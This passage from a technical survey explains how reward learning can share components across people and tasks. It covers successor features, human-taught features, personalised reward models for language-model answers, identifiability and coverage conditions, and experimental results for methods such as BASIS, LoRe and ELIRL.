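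Fitting L is a convex problem when the weights are fixed, but fitting a deep network is not, so different starting points can lead to different features. The size of the model also matters, as the number of components does in ELIRL. Barreto and colleagues warn that a model with too many features or parameters may turn into a set of independent reward models, while one with too few can't capture the preferences in the data.

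### Successor features

A robot has to plan, so it needs long-run values as well as immediate rewards. When rewards are linear in the weights, values are too. The successor features of a policy are the discounted feature totals that it can expect after action a in state s:

ψ(s,a) = E[φ(s₀,a₀) + γφ(s₁,a₁) + γ²φ(s₂,a₂) + …], with s₀ = s and a₀ = a.

Multiplying by a person's weights gives the policy's value for that person:

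Q(s,a) = ψ(s,a)·w.

Suppose a robot knows two ways of clearing the kitchen. Rushing gives discounted totals of 10 plates put away and 6 units of noise, and working carefully gives 8 plates and 1 unit of noise. For an owner with weights of 1 on plates and −0.2 on noise, rushing is worth 8.8 and working carefully is worth 7.8. For a housemate with weights of 1 and −1, rushing is worth 4 and working carefully is worth 7. The robot can switch to the careful policy for the housemate without planning again.

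In each state, the robot can compare all the policies it knows and take the action with the highest value under the current weights. If the successor features are exact, this rule, called generalised policy improvement, produces a policy at least as good as every policy in the collection. The result may still be far from the optimal policy, because successor features describe only the policies that produced them.

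*Basis for Intentions* (Abdulhai, Jaques and Levine, 2022) uses successor features to give an IRL learner experience before it sees any demonstrations. The method, BASIS, first practises many tasks in one environment by ordinary reinforcement learning with observed rewards. It learns one set of features φ and one network for ψ across all the tasks, plus a weight vector w for each task. Training pushes φ·w towards the observed rewards and ψ·w towards the values of good actions. It also pushes ψ to equal the current φ plus γ times ψ at the next step.

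After practice, BASIS infers the unknown reward of a demonstrator. It starts w at the average of the practice tasks' weights and assumes that the probability of an action is proportional to exp(ψ·w). It then adjusts both w and the successor features ψ to make the demonstrated actions probable, while keeping ψ consistent with φ. ψ has to change because the demonstrator follows a new policy. The features φ stay fixed after practice, and the inferred reward is φ·w.

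In one test, BASIS practised picking a single kind of fruit in each task and then watched a demonstrator with an 80 per cent preference for red fruit and 20 per cent for orange. The method is well suited to such mixtures of familiar goals, and BASIS surpassed its competitors with less than a third as many demonstrations. Practice requires only a simulator, so it is cheaper than collecting demonstrations. But Abdulhai and colleagues acknowledge that somebody has to design practice tasks relevant to what the demonstrator wants. If no practice task rewards orange fruit, practice does not train φ to distinguish it.

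### Learning features by watching others

An automated car can watch the drivers around it but can't see their rewards. For such cases, Filos, Lyle and colleagues (2021), in *PsiPhi-Learning*, developed a method that learns features and weights from behaviour alone. It needs to know which agent produced each trajectory, and it alternates between two steps:

1. For each agent k, find successor features ψₖ and weights wₖ that make the agent's actions probable, using the same exponential rule as BASIS.
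2. Find one set of features φ, shared by all agents, that accounts for the change in successor features from each step to the next: φ(s,a) ≈ ψₖ(s,a) − γψₖ(s′,a′).

With a single agent and w fixed at 1, ψ is the ordinary value function and φ is the reward. The second step then works backwards from values to rewards, as Bajgar and colleagues later did. Filos and colleagues prove that the minimisers explain the demonstrations up to potential shaping, so it remains ambiguous whether the agent wants a loaded dishwasher or enjoys loading it.

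To take up a task of its own, the learner observes some rewards and then finds its weights by least squares, choosing the w that minimises the sum of (φ·w − r)². Filos and colleagues tested this in a grid world with coloured coins. Three of the learned features responded mainly to red, green and yellow coins. The agent then faced four new tasks, in which red and green coins could each be good or bad. Before any practice, it scored the maximum of 1.0 when both were good, but only 0.2 when one was bad and −0.4 when both were. After one episode, it scored 1.0 on all four tasks. A method that combined imitation with reinforcement learning needed up to 100 episodes to do the same.

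The inferred rewards were less reliable in a video game with raw pixel inputs. An agent trained on these rewards earned 35 per cent of the return it could earn with the true reward, compared with 92 per cent in a simulated roundabout. Directly copying the demonstrators' actions in the game did about as well, at 37 per cent.

Filos and colleagues also bound how much value the agent can lose by relying on the policies it has watched. Apart from errors in the learned features, the loss is at most

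2φₘₐₓ‖w′ − wⱼ‖ / (1 − γ),

where φₘₐₓ limits the size of the features, w′ is the new task's weight vector and wⱼ is the nearest demonstrated one. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, φₘₐₓ is 1 and γ is 0.95, so that no policy can lose more than 20. At a distance of 0.1 from the nearest demonstrated task, the bound is 4. At 0.5 it reaches 20 and guarantees nothing. Shared features make it easy to describe a new combination of concerns, but the agent may still have to learn how to act on it.

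### Features taught directly by people

BASIS and PsiPhi-learning have to infer features and weights from the same evidence. In *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features*, Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2022) point out that this evidence can be ambiguous. When an owner demonstrates carrying a cup around a laptop, the path could reflect a preference for avoiding the laptop, keeping the cup upright or moving in curves. They therefore have people teach each feature separately with a "feature trace", moving the robot from a state where the feature is strong to one where it is weak. For the laptop, the person starts with the robot's hand above it and draws the hand away. *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (2020), which introduced the method, also describes traces for "cup upright", where the person turns an upside-down cup over, and for personal space, where the person moves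 the hand away from someone's face, further to the front than to the sides.

A network learns the feature from the order of the states. If s comes before s′ in a trace, training raises σ(φ(s) − φ(s′)), which is the Bradley–Terry probability with feature values in place of rewards. A trace of 31 states, about the average length, provides 465 ordered pairs. Another training term gives the starts of all traces the same high value and the ends of all traces the same low value.

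The robot can also detect when it lacks a feature. After a person pushes its arm, it calculates the most efficient push that would have changed the known features by the same amount. If the actual push was much less efficient, the person was probably trying to change something else. The robot then asks for traces, adds the new feature with a weight of zero, and uses the original push to update the weight.

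An expert who knew the algorithm could teach a real robot arm simple features using four traces for each. Twelve novices, all with technical backgrounds, then taught three features by dragging a simulated arm with a mouse. The errors in their features were much closer to the expert's than to those of untrained networks. When the robot lacked only one feature, adding the novices' version gave more accurate rewards than training a deep network on expert demonstrations. When the reward was built entirely from the novices' features, this advantage was no longer reliable. Bobu and colleagues partly attribute this to the mouse. The comparison also favoured the deep network, because its data came from an expert moving the real arm. The researchers told the novices which features to teach, and it isn't clear how anyone would give a trace for something as abstract as comfort.

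SIRL asks for less. A person watches three trajectories and picks the two that are most alike. With D for the squared distance between the features of two trajectories, the loss is

max(0, D(P₁,P₂) − D(P₁,N) + α),

plus the same term with P₁ and P₂ exchanged. Here P₁ and P₂ are the similar pair, N is the odd one out and α is a margin. Training moves similar trajectories together and the third away from them. Two people who want opposite things from the laptop can still agree that two trajectories pass equally close to it.

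In simulations with 1,000 questions, this produced better features than learning from the same number of preferences. Features learned from preferences were often worse than those of an untrained network. In a simple grid world, ten simulated people gave better features than fifty, because with fifty, each person could make only twenty comparisons. The earlier bound favoured one comparison from each of many people, but it concerns how accurately data can measure a given model's error. When learning features, each additional person adds weights to estimate.

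Bobu and colleagues collected 100 similarity answers from each of ten participants. Training on these answers halved the error in recovering the true features compared with an untrained network. The learned features also predicted preferences better, even for participants whose similarity answers were left out of training. The effect was much smaller than in simulation. The experimenters had also explained the two relevant features beforehand, and some participants struggled when the two conflicted.

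In *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024) start from named features and ask people which ones affected a choice. If someone picks one mushroom over another for its colour and shape, the learner assumes that weight was irrelevant and adds a copy of the comparison with the two mushrooms' weights swapped. Five irrelevant features would give up to 31 extra comparisons from one answer. The method learns the reward weights faster, but it depends on people mentioning every feature that mattered.

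### Reward features for language-model answers

Two models from 2025 apply the idea to people choosing between answers from a language model. Barreto and colleagues call theirs a reward-feature model. They take a pre-trained language model and replace its final layer with d outputs, which serve as the features φ(x,y) of an answer y to a prompt x. The data are ordinary comparisons with one addition, an anonymous label that shows who made each choice. Training fits the features and everyone's weights together:

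minimise over φ and all wₕ: −Σₕ Σᵢ log σ(wₕ·[φ(xᵢ,yᵢ) − φ(xᵢ,yᵢ′)]),

where h runs over people, i runs over the choices of person h, and yᵢ is the answer that the person preferred. The labels matter because they let the network learn features on which people disagree. If the network learns a single reward for everyone, a feature that half of them like and half dislike may cancel out, and a later personal layer can't recover it.

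*LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) arrives at almost the same model by adapting an approach from recommendation systems. Those systems often model rewards as a low-rank matrix with a row for each user and a column for each item. The matrix is the product of a table of user weights and a much smaller table of basis rewards. For language models, the items are all possible pairs of prompts and answers, which are far too many for a table, so LoRe uses a network to compute the basis rewards.

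In its simplest version, the network is a linear map A applied to 4,096 numbers e(x,y) from a frozen reward model. The personal reward is then w·(Ae) = (Aᵀw)·e, which is the same as the shared basis with Aᵀ as L. Ten basis rewards would require 40,960 shared numbers, plus ten for each person. LoRe can also use a small nonlinear network or adjust earlier layers of the language model.

The LoRe objective differs from the one above in two ways. Like ELIRL's objective, it averages the loss over each person's data, so everyone has equal influence. It also requires each person's weights to be non-negative and sum to one, so every personal reward is a weighted average of the basis rewards.

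When a newcomer arrives, both models freeze φ and minimise the same loss over the newcomer's weights alone. Each choice enters through the fixed vector

δ = φ(x, chosen answer) − φ(x, rejected answer).

The loss −log σ(w·δ) is a convex function of a quantity that is linear in w, so the total loss is convex in w. This is ordinary logistic regression, and any local minimum is a global one. LoRe's rule preserves this property because averaging two permitted weight vectors gives another permitted vector. Joint training has no such guarantee, since it multiplies unknown weights by unknown features. Barreto and colleagues accept this imbalance because training can use plenty of data and computing power, while a newcomer supplies little of either.

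The linear form also helps when the system produces answers, because existing methods can steer a language model towards any weighted sum of known rewards. The system can therefore use the newcomer's weights without training another model. In most settings tested, both models predicted new users' choices better than a single reward for everybody did.

### Fitting one newcomer

Suppose the network has learned two features of an answer, detail and humour, and a newcomer makes three choices. The second and third columns give δ for each choice. The others give the probability that the model assigns to the newcomer's actual choice.

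| Choice | Detail | Humour | At the start | After one step | At the best fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.82 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 1 | −2 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| 3 | −1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.32 |

The weights start at (0, 0). Gradient descent with a step size of 1 adds each δ, multiplied by the probability that the model gave to the rejected answer. At the start this is 0.5 every time, so the new weights are

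0.5 × [(2, 1) + (1, −2) + (−1, 0)] = (1, −0.5).

The model now predicts the first two choices well and the third badly, so the third has the most influence on the next step. That step gives (0.75, −0.56), close to the best fit of (0.76, −0.54). The newcomer seems to like detail and dislike humour, but the usual approximate standard errors are about 1.0 and 1.2, so even the signs are uncertain.

If the newcomer had made only the first two choices, no weights would fit best. Weights of (1, 0) predict both choices correctly, (10, 0) predict them with more confidence, and the loss, though convex, keeps falling as the weights grow. A learner therefore needs a penalty on large weights, or a prior such as the population distribution of a hierarchical model.

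LoRe's rule prevents the problem because no weight can exceed one. But with the same two features and all three choices, it gives detail a weight of 1 and humour a weight of 0. The dislike of humour is lost because representing it would require a negative weight, which the rule forbids. If training had included people who dislike humour, LoRe could have learned a third basis reward for seriousness, the negative of humour. The best weights would then be about 0.64 on detail, 0 on humour and 0.36 on seriousness. If every basis reward ranks one answer above another, LoRe also cannot represent a newcomer with the opposite preference, whereas a reward-feature model can do so with negative weights.

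### Concerns that the features leave out

The third choice went against the newcomer's apparent taste for detail. It may have been a slip, or the more detailed answer may have been full of jargon, which neither feature records. If nobody in training minded jargon, representing it would not have improved the network's predictions. Two answers that differ only in jargon would then have the same features, so δ is zero and the model gives each an even chance of being chosen, whatever the weights. If jargon tends to accompany detail, the result may be worse, because the newcomer's dislike of jargon will be fitted as a negative weight on detail.

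Training on more varied people would leave fewer concerns missing. Designers can also add features by hand for concerns they can foresee. Barreto and colleagues suggest safety, helpfulness and factuality, which a linear model can include as extra entries in φ. With similarity questions, a model can learn concerns that did not affect any preference in the training data, as long as the people answering notice the difference. BASIS keeps adjusting its successor features for each newcomer, but this does not solve the problem of missing concerns, because its reward still uses the features from practice.

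The robot that asks for a missing feature addresses the problem more directly. With a few minutes of the newcomer's time, it can learn something that no earlier user cared about. But it can mistake a clumsy push for evidence of a missing feature, and the newcomer has to know what is missing and be able to demonstrate it. Some preferences may not divide into features at all. Peng and colleagues give the example of someone who prefers a football to a basketball and doesn't otherwise care about size, colour or bounce.

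*A Shared Low-Rank Adaptation Approach to Personalized RLHF* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) drops the assumption that everyone shares the same features. It adds BWᵢ to a parameter matrix inside the network for person i, where everyone shares B and Wᵢ is personal. Two people's networks can then compute different features from the same answer. On a set of summaries of Reddit posts, this method correctly predicted 74.65 per cent of choices with one language model, compared with 73.25 per cent for the best earlier method. B still limits the directions in which a person's network can change, but each person has many more numbers to estimate. If the parameter matrix has 4,096 columns and BWᵢ has rank 8, Wᵢ contains 32,768 numbers, whereas the newcomer with three choices had only two to estimate.

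## Whether shared structure can be recovered from behaviour

A model with thousands of parameters for each person can represent almost any preference, but behaviour may not contain enough information to estimate them. The same question applies to models with only a few shared components. Tran and colleagues argue that pooling demonstrations provides evidence that no single demonstrator does, because some people visit states that others miss. One objection is that a single person's behaviour is already consistent with too many reward functions, and sharing adds more unknowns, the components and their coefficients.

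If 50 people act in one environment with 100 states, each person's behaviour leaves one free number per state, so fitting their rewards separately leaves 5,000 numbers undetermined, however much behaviour is observed. If all 50 rewards are built from three shared components, the learner can still add potential shaping to any component. This adds a multiple of the same shaping to each person's reward and changes nobody's behaviour, so at least 300 numbers remain free. Sharing can therefore remove much of the ambiguity, but the rest remains even if more people are observed in the same environment.

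### Different components, same rewards

Sharing also creates an ambiguity that separate rewards don't have. For any invertible matrix A with one row and one column per component,

Ls = (LA)(A⁻¹s).

For any invertible matrix A, the components LA with coefficients A⁻¹s give every task the same reward as the components L with coefficients s, so no demonstration in any environment can distinguish the two versions. For example, if the true components are tidiness and quiet, the learner might find their sum and their difference instead.

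| Reward | Coefficients on tidiness and quiet | Coefficients on sum and difference |
|---|---|---|
| Twice tidiness | (2, 0) | (1, 1) |
| Three times quiet | (0, 3) | (1.5, −1.5) |
| Tidiness plus quiet | (1, 1) | (1, 0) |

Behaviour can therefore be enough to recover the rewards but not the components. A robot that only needs the rewards can use either version. But someone who labels a learned component "dislike of noise" has no evidence for the label. The split into a common part and remainders was ambiguous for a similar reason.

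An extra assumption, usually sparsity, can determine which version is correct. The first two rewards in the table need one component each in the true version and two each in the mixed version, so a learner that prefers fewer components per task would choose the true version. Lachapelle, Deleu and colleagues (2022), in *Synergies between Disentanglement and Sparsity*, analysed this for ordinary prediction tasks with shared features. They first proved that maximum likelihood gives the same predictions for every invertible mixture of the features. They then proved that if each task can use no more features than it truly needs, the features that still fit the data perfectly are the true ones, up to order and scale.

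The proof assumes infinitely many tasks. It also assumes that the weights vary sufficiently among tasks that use the same features, which rules out a population whose weights take only a few fixed values. If everyone who wants tidy plates wants quiet to exactly the same degree, the sparsest description has a single component for both. If most tasks resemble the third row of the table, the mixed version is sparser.

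Mixing can also reduce accuracy. In a simulation where each task needed only 5 per cent of the features, Lachapelle and colleagues found that a sparsity penalty gave better predictions with unmixed features than with mixed ones when data were very scarce. The difference disappeared with more data. ELIRL uses the same kind of penalty and often has few demonstrations, so it could gain from finding the right components. The theorem does not guarantee that it will find them, because ELIRL has finitely many tasks and infers its rewards from behaviour.

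### Low rank in what people do

Even the number of components the learner needs depends on how it resolves the ambiguity in each person's reward. Suppose two people both load plates nine times in ten. If the learner infers that both want the plates in the dishwasher, one component is enough. If it infers that one of them instead enjoys the act of loading, it needs two, even though they behave identically.

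Tran and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming low rank in people's choices. (*Provable Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* can assume it of the rewards more safely, because its agents observe rewards directly.) Their method takes many people who act in the same environment with different rewards. For each person i, it compares every action a with a fixed reference action a₀:

Θᵢ(s,a) = log πᵢ(a|s) − log πᵢ(a₀|s) = Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ φⱼ(s,a).

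These log-odds are called logits. The k functions φⱼ are the same for everyone, and Wᵢⱼ are one person's coefficients. The method fits both by maximum likelihood, with a penalty that favours low rank. Because the assumption concerns choices, a researcher can test it by checking how well the method predicts them with different values of k. Having few reward components does not guarantee that the assumption holds, because planning is nonlinear, so four components can produce more than four patterns of choice.

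The next step is to turn log-policies into rewards. This requires choosing one reward from the many that fit, and Tran and colleagues do so with a normalisation. They assume that each state's reward, averaged over actions in fixed proportions, equals a known number that is the same for every person. In their experiments the proportions are equal and the number is zero. The reward then comes from two equations, where the bar denotes the average over actions:

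F(s,a) = log π(a|s) + γ Σ T(s′|s,a) F̄(s′),

r(s,a) = F(s,a) − F̄(s).

In the plate example, with a discount factor of 0.5, F̄ is −2.4 in both states. Loading a plate and leaving a loaded one each get a reward of 1.1, and the other two actions get −1.1. This reward reproduces the owner's behaviour but differs from both earlier rewards. If only the present step counts, it gives odds of 9 to 1 in favour of loading, while the earlier two give even odds and 81 to 1.

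The normalisation is therefore a substantial assumption about what people want. If a reward depends only on the state, its average over actions is the reward itself, so requiring people to share that average would give them all the same reward. This rules out two people who disagree only about where the plates should be. Tran and colleagues list relaxing the shared normalisation as future work.

The two equations use only sums and averages, so the reward is an affine function of the log-policy (a linear function plus a fixed offset). The reward for a weighted sum of components is therefore the same weighted sum of their individual rewards, apart from the offset. This lets the learner solve the equation for F once per component and combine the results. With 128 people and four components, it solves four equations instead of 128.

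The logits are not quite log-policies. Converting them means subtracting log Σ exp Θᵢ(s,b), summed over all actions b, so that the probabilities add up to one. This term is not linear in the coefficients, and including it would again require a separate calculation for each person. Tran and colleagues drop it in practice, although their theorem covers the exact version.

If leaving the plate is the reference action in the plate example, dropping the term halves the rewards from 1.1 to 0.55. A robot that planned with the halved rewards would load a plate at odds of 3 to 1 instead of 9 to 1. Tran and colleagues found little difference between the two versions in their simulations. The exact version did better in five of twelve comparisons, the approximation did better in five, and two showed no clear difference. But they measured accuracy by correlation with the true rewards, which would stay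 the same if every reward were halved. The exact version took 1.1 to 1.9 times as long as the approximation with five or eight tasks, and the gap widens with more tasks.

### States that a person never visited

Pooling can fill in missing behaviour if the observations of different people overlap in the right way. With a single component, one person's logits are always a fixed multiple of another's. The owner has logits of 1 in the kitchen and 2 in the hall, and has never been seen in the study. The housemate has logits of 4 in the hall and 6 in the study, and has never been seen in the kitchen. In the hall, the housemate's logit is twice the owner's, so the owner's logit in the study must be 3 and the housemate's in the kitchen 2. Without the observations in the hall, the multiple would be unknown and neither gap could be filled.

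With two components, one overlapping person is no longer enough. Here are three people's logits for tidying up an object in each room.

| | Kitchen | Hall | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Housemate | 3 | −1 | −1 |
| Guest | 4 | 1 | not observed |

In the kitchen and the hall, the guest's logit is the sum of the owner's and the housemate's. If two components describe everyone, the same must hold in the study, so the guest's logit there is 1. The guest never entered the study, but the owner and the housemate together revealed both components there.

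If the housemate's row were 2, 4 and 4, twice the owner's in every room, there would still be two components, because the guest's row is not a multiple of the owner's. But observing the owner and the housemate in the study would reveal only the component they share, so the guest's logit there could be anything, however many observations were made.

The coverage condition of Tran and colleagues makes this precise. Let d(i,s) be the share of all observations that come from person i in state s, and let Δ be a possible error in the fitted logits. Coverage is

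c₀ = min over Δ of [ Σ d(i,s)‖Δ(i,s)‖² / Σ‖Δ(i,s)‖² ],

where both sums run over all people and states, and the minimum covers only errors that are roughly compatible with low rank. If c₀ is positive, every such error changes the predictions somewhere that the learner has data. At a minimum, the people who visit each state must between them span all the components, and each person must visit states that do the same. Tran and colleagues give an example with two tasks and two states in which one task never visits the second state, and they prove that c₀ is still at least 1/76.

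Their theorem states that when c₀ is positive, the error in the logits shrinks towards zero as data accumulate, even for states that a person never visits. For n observations, N people, S states and A actions, the leading term is proportional to

(1/c₀) √( kν log(2(N + SA)/δ) / n ),

where δ is the permitted chance of failure and ν is roughly the largest share of the data that comes from one person or one state. The theorem also bounds the resulting loss when someone plans with the learned rewards in a new environment. This loss depends on how strongly that environment's states magnify errors in the logits.

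If the data are spread evenly, the typical error in one logit is proportional to √(k·max(N,S)/n) for a shared fit, ignoring logarithms, and to √(NS/n) for separate fits. With 100 people, 100 states and four components, sharing makes the error about five times smaller. But the constants omitted from these formulas are very large. In the example with two tasks, with logits no larger than 2.2, the full bound needs about 4 × 10¹⁵ observations to guarantee a total error below 1 with 95 per cent confidence. The theorem is useful for understanding the role of coverage, but not for deciding how much data to collect.

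Tran and colleagues tested the role of coverage by deleting observations. In selected states, they removed progressively more observations of the people who contributed most to the best-covered direction, refitting the model each time. They removed the same number of observations from a matched set of states without targeting that direction, and none from a third set. Error in the targeted direction grew steadily with the number of deletions. The additional error relative to the matched states was concentrated in that direction, so losing observations of those particular people, and not just losing data, caused it.

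They then measured how well the method recovered rewards in states that a person had never visited but others had. The simulations were a motorway with traffic, a grid of four rooms with coloured objects, and a recommender system whose users tire of topics they have clicked on too often. The table gives the correlation between the recovered and true rewards for 128 tasks with 500 decisions each. The last column gives the results for a method that sorts people into four clusters.

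| Simulation | Shared components | Separate fits | Clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway | 0.88 | 0.74 | 0.88 |
| Four rooms | 0.53 | 0.39 | 0.24 |
| Recommender | 0.78 | 0.18 | 0.35 |

In the motorway simulation, separate fits had a correlation of −0.10 with 100 decisions per task, while the shared model reached 0.84. With 10,000 decisions, separate fits did nearly as well as the shared model, because each driver had visited most kinds of state. In the other two simulations, the gap remained. Fitting one reward to everyone did badly throughout. With 128 tasks, the shared method was 4 to 13 times faster than separate fits that used the same reward calculation.

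The true rewards were normalised in the same way as the learned ones, so these correlations don't test the normalisation. A transfer test in the recommender simulation comes closer to testing it, because it compares the return from the learned rewards with the best possible return under the true ones. Tran and colleagues showed each user fewer and fewer items on their favourite topic, which pushed users into states they had rarely or never visited. The shared model earned the highest returns across these changes. Returns for two single-task methods fell by about 17 points for every extra 10 percentage points of time spent in previously unvisited states, while the shared model's returns showed no clear change. Tran and colleagues did not run this test in the other simulations, where ordinary behaviour already covered the relevant features.

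All the data are synthetic, and Tran and colleagues say the method has yet to be validated on real behaviour. Every simulated reward combined four hidden features, and the main experiments used four components, though the method was not very sensitive to the number of components. Accuracy fell gradually when there were too few. In the recommender simulation it levelled off at four components, but in the other two it kept improving beyond four, as one would expect if planning adds to the number of patterns.

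### Diversity when everyone faces the same choices

People who compare answers from a language model needn't have gaps in different places, since the system can draw everyone's questions from the same distribution. The remaining requirement is that the people themselves differ enough. Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, study a model with shared learned features and individual weights wᵢ. For N people and k features, they require the smallest eigenvalue of

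Σᵢ wᵢwᵢᵀ

to be at least proportional to N/k. This eigenvalue measures how much the population as a whole cares about the direction it cares about least. Suppose the features are detail and humour, and everyone's weights have length one. If 50 people care only about detail and 50 only about humour, the smallest eigenvalue is 50, the highest possible. If 99 care about detail and one about humour, it is 1. The learner then has to discover humour from a single person's choices, however many people like detail it recruits.

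Under this condition, Park and colleagues show that the learned features approach the true ones up to a rotation or reflection, so the named components again cannot be recovered. The result also requires that two sets of features that predict almost equally well for a diverse population be nearly the same after such a transformation. They prove this for linear features but assume it for neural networks.

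The bound on the loss from using the learned rewards has two main parts. The part from learning the features shrinks as the total number of comparisons grows, while the part from learning one person's k weights shrinks only as that person makes more comparisons. Diversity ensures that the population provides evidence about every feature, though how many people this takes in practice is a separate question.

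### What several environments add

Better coverage and greater diversity don't remove the ambiguity caused by potential shaping, which is why Tran and colleagues need a normalisation. Watching the same person in a different environment can remove it, because the true reward must be among those that fit the behaviour in both environments. Cao and colleagues proved that two suitable environments are enough, but their condition is hard to check. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) replaces that condition with a calculation.

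With n states, two environments leave 2n unknown values. Requiring both to have the same reward gives one linear equation for each pair of state and action. The reward is determined up to a constant exactly when the matrix of these equations has rank 2n − 1. If the environments differ only in their discount factors, there is a simpler test: subtract every other action's transition matrix from that of the first action, stack the differences, and check that the rank is n − 1. In the plate example there are two states, and moving the plate and leaving it have transition matrices whose difference is

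[ −1, 1 ; 1, −1 ].

Its rank is 1, as required, so observing the owner under two discount factors is enough to distinguish wanting the plates loaded from liking to load them.

Suppose the state also records whether it is raining. The owner may love or hate rain, but nothing the owner does affects it, so the owner's behaviour provides no evidence of this preference in any environment. Rolland and colleagues prove that the reward cannot be fully identified when such a variable exists, no matter how many environments the learner observes. This is harmless as long as the robot cannot affect the variable either, but it would matter if the variable were the setting of a thermostat that the robot can reach and the owner can't.

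A robot often does not need to identify the reward fully. Rolland and colleagues also give conditions under which a reward that fits two environments leads to the best behaviour in a third, even if the reward remains ambiguous. Restricting rewards to a few known features makes identification easier. In practice the learner has to estimate the transition probabilities, and small errors can change the rank of a matrix, so the test must be modified.

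A learner that can choose among environments should pick the ones that resolve most of the ambiguity. Amin and Singh showed that when the set of environments is fixed, greedily choosing the most informative one is optimal up to logarithmic factors. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, extend this approach to finite numbers of demonstrations. They assume a linear reward with known features and a demonstrator who follows the maximum-entropy rule.

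Their measure of information is the curvature of the best achievable value as the reward weights change. Like the Hessian in ELIRL, it is zero in directions about which behaviour provides no evidence, such as potential shaping. The method has two phases:

1. Visit every environment in turn until the reward estimate is reasonably reliable.
2. Repeatedly choose the environment that adds the most information relative to what the learner already has.

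Suppose the learner has 100 units of information about the weight on plates and 1 unit about noise. One kitchen would add 10 units about plates, a relative gain of 0.1. Another would add 2 units about noise, a relative gain of 2. The method chooses the second kitchen even though it provides less information in total.

Villin and colleagues prove that, after the first phase, the loss in the worst of the available environments shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations. The number of environments affects the length of the first phase but not this rate. In an environment outside the set, the loss may also include error from directions that none of the available environments covers, and more demonstrations cannot reduce that error.

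In simulations with 100 random mazes, a version that skipped the first phase did as well with 20 demonstrations as visiting the mazes in turn did with 100. It often chose mazes in which walls blocked every goal. In those mazes the demonstrator wandered at random, which showed that all the reachable cells were equally good. In another set of simulations, all the environments revealed the same information about the reward, and choosing between them made no difference. The experiments used small state spaces and exact planning, and Villin and colleagues leave larger problems to future work.

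These results concern one reward at a time, but a shared basis could reduce how many people must demonstrate in more than one environment. Suppose everyone's reward is a weighted sum of the same three components, and three people with linearly independent coefficients each demonstrate in two suitable environments. The learner then knows their rewards up to constants, and everyone else's reward is a combination of theirs. For each additional person, the learner would need only three coefficients, which it could infer from demonstrations in a single environment. This fails if some combination of the components is pure potential shaping in that environment. If one component is a wish for loaded plates and another is a liking for loading, scaled as in the plate example, behaviour in one kitchen determines only the sum of their coefficients.

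## Whether sharing helps later tasks and earlier ones

Proofs that a learner can recover shared reward components assume far more data than a household robot will have. Imperfect components might still help the robot learn its next chore, but they might also worsen its reward estimate for a chore it learned months ago. Both effects are easiest to measure when researchers know the true rewards, so most experiments use simulated demonstrators.

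### A hundred tasks in sequence

Mendez and colleagues tested ELIRL in two simulated worlds with 100 tasks each. One of them, Objectworld, is a grid of 1,024 cells with objects in random places. Each object has one of five outer colours and gives a constant reward in the 5-by-5 block of cells around it. For each task, the researchers picked two to four outer colours that affected the reward and drew a value for each from between −10 and 5. The objects also had inner colours as distractions, which did not affect the reward. The learner received 32 demonstrations per task, each 16 steps long.

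The other world was a three-lane motorway with 100 drivers. Each driver preferred either the left or the right lane and either the second or the fourth of four speeds. The strength of each preference was a random number between 0 and 5. The learner saw 256 demonstrations from each driver, each again 16 steps long.

Mendez and colleagues trained ELIRL's components on 10 to 100 tasks, then tested its rewards on all 100, including any not used to learn the components. Each test used a new random layout, so a reward that fitted only the original layout would do badly. They averaged the results over 20 random task orders.

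The experiments measured two kinds of error. The reward difference is the distance between the learned and true rewards after both are standardised. The value difference is the return that an agent loses by planning with the learned reward instead of the true one. The reward difference can rise without the value difference, for example when the learned reward is wrong only in a state that no sensible agent would visit.

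Once enough tasks had contributed to the components, ELIRL learned more accurate rewards than separate maximum-entropy fits, and the policies trained on them earned more reward. The advantage grew with the number of tasks. A Gaussian-process method, which fits each task alone but can learn non-linear rewards, was a stronger competitor. ELIRL outperformed it only after re-fitting the coefficients of earlier tasks to the latest components. The Gaussian-process method was far slower.

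| Average learning time per task | Objectworld | Motorway |
|---|---|---|
| Separate maximum-entropy IRL | 16.6 s | 18.3 s |
| ELIRL | 17.1 s | 21.4 s |
| ELIRL with re-fitting | 17.1 s | 21.4 s |
| Gaussian processes | 1,008.2 s | 392.1 s |

Every method in these tests received the same demonstrations, so the tests measure how much sharing improves accuracy with a fixed amount of data. The original reason for sharing was to reduce the number of demonstrations an owner has to give, which these tests do not directly measure.

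To see what the components had learned, Mendez and colleagues also planned with one component at a time. One component responded to orange objects, another to green and yellow ones, and a third to green, blue and yellow ones. The best arrangement would have been one colour per component. ELIRL didn't find that arrangement but still helped, which is expected if different mixtures of components can produce the same rewards.

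A smaller test compared ELIRL with an earlier multi-task method that sorts tasks into clusters. It used a 64-cell grid and 30 tasks with five demonstrations each. ELIRL learned more accurate rewards and took about one second per task, while the clustering method took more than 20 minutes. On 50 navigation tasks with continuous movement, ELIRL again did better than its single-task counterpart after training on enough tasks.

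### More tasks or fewer demonstrations

Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf found a similar pattern with their hierarchical model in 2011. In one experiment they used a small problem called the chain, whose states lie in a row, and divided ten demonstrations among one, two, five or ten tasks. The more tasks there were, the further the model outperformed an imitator that copied the demonstrated actions. But with ten tasks the imitator had only one demonstration of each, which would have hurt its results, so the comparison cannot separate the benefit of sharing from the benefit of inferring rewards when data are scarce.

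Their other experiment separates them better. They generated random decision problems, drew each task's reward from a common population, and gave the learner one 50-step demonstration per task. The hierarchical model, which expected tasks to differ, had lower losses as the number of tasks grew. A flat version, which assumed that all demonstrations shared one reward, slowly got worse. With 20 tasks, the flat model's policies still beat the imperfect demonstrators, but the hierarchical model's were clearly better.

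BASIS, which trains on many tasks before it receives demonstrations, provides more direct evidence on how many demonstrations are needed. Abdulhai and colleagues compared it with two single-task methods and with a version trained beforehand using IRL instead of ordinary reinforcement learning. In the fruit-picking world, BASIS predicted the demonstrator's reward better after 100 demonstrations than the others did after 1,000. On a simulated motorway, BASIS needed only one demonstration to reach a lower reward error than any competitor.

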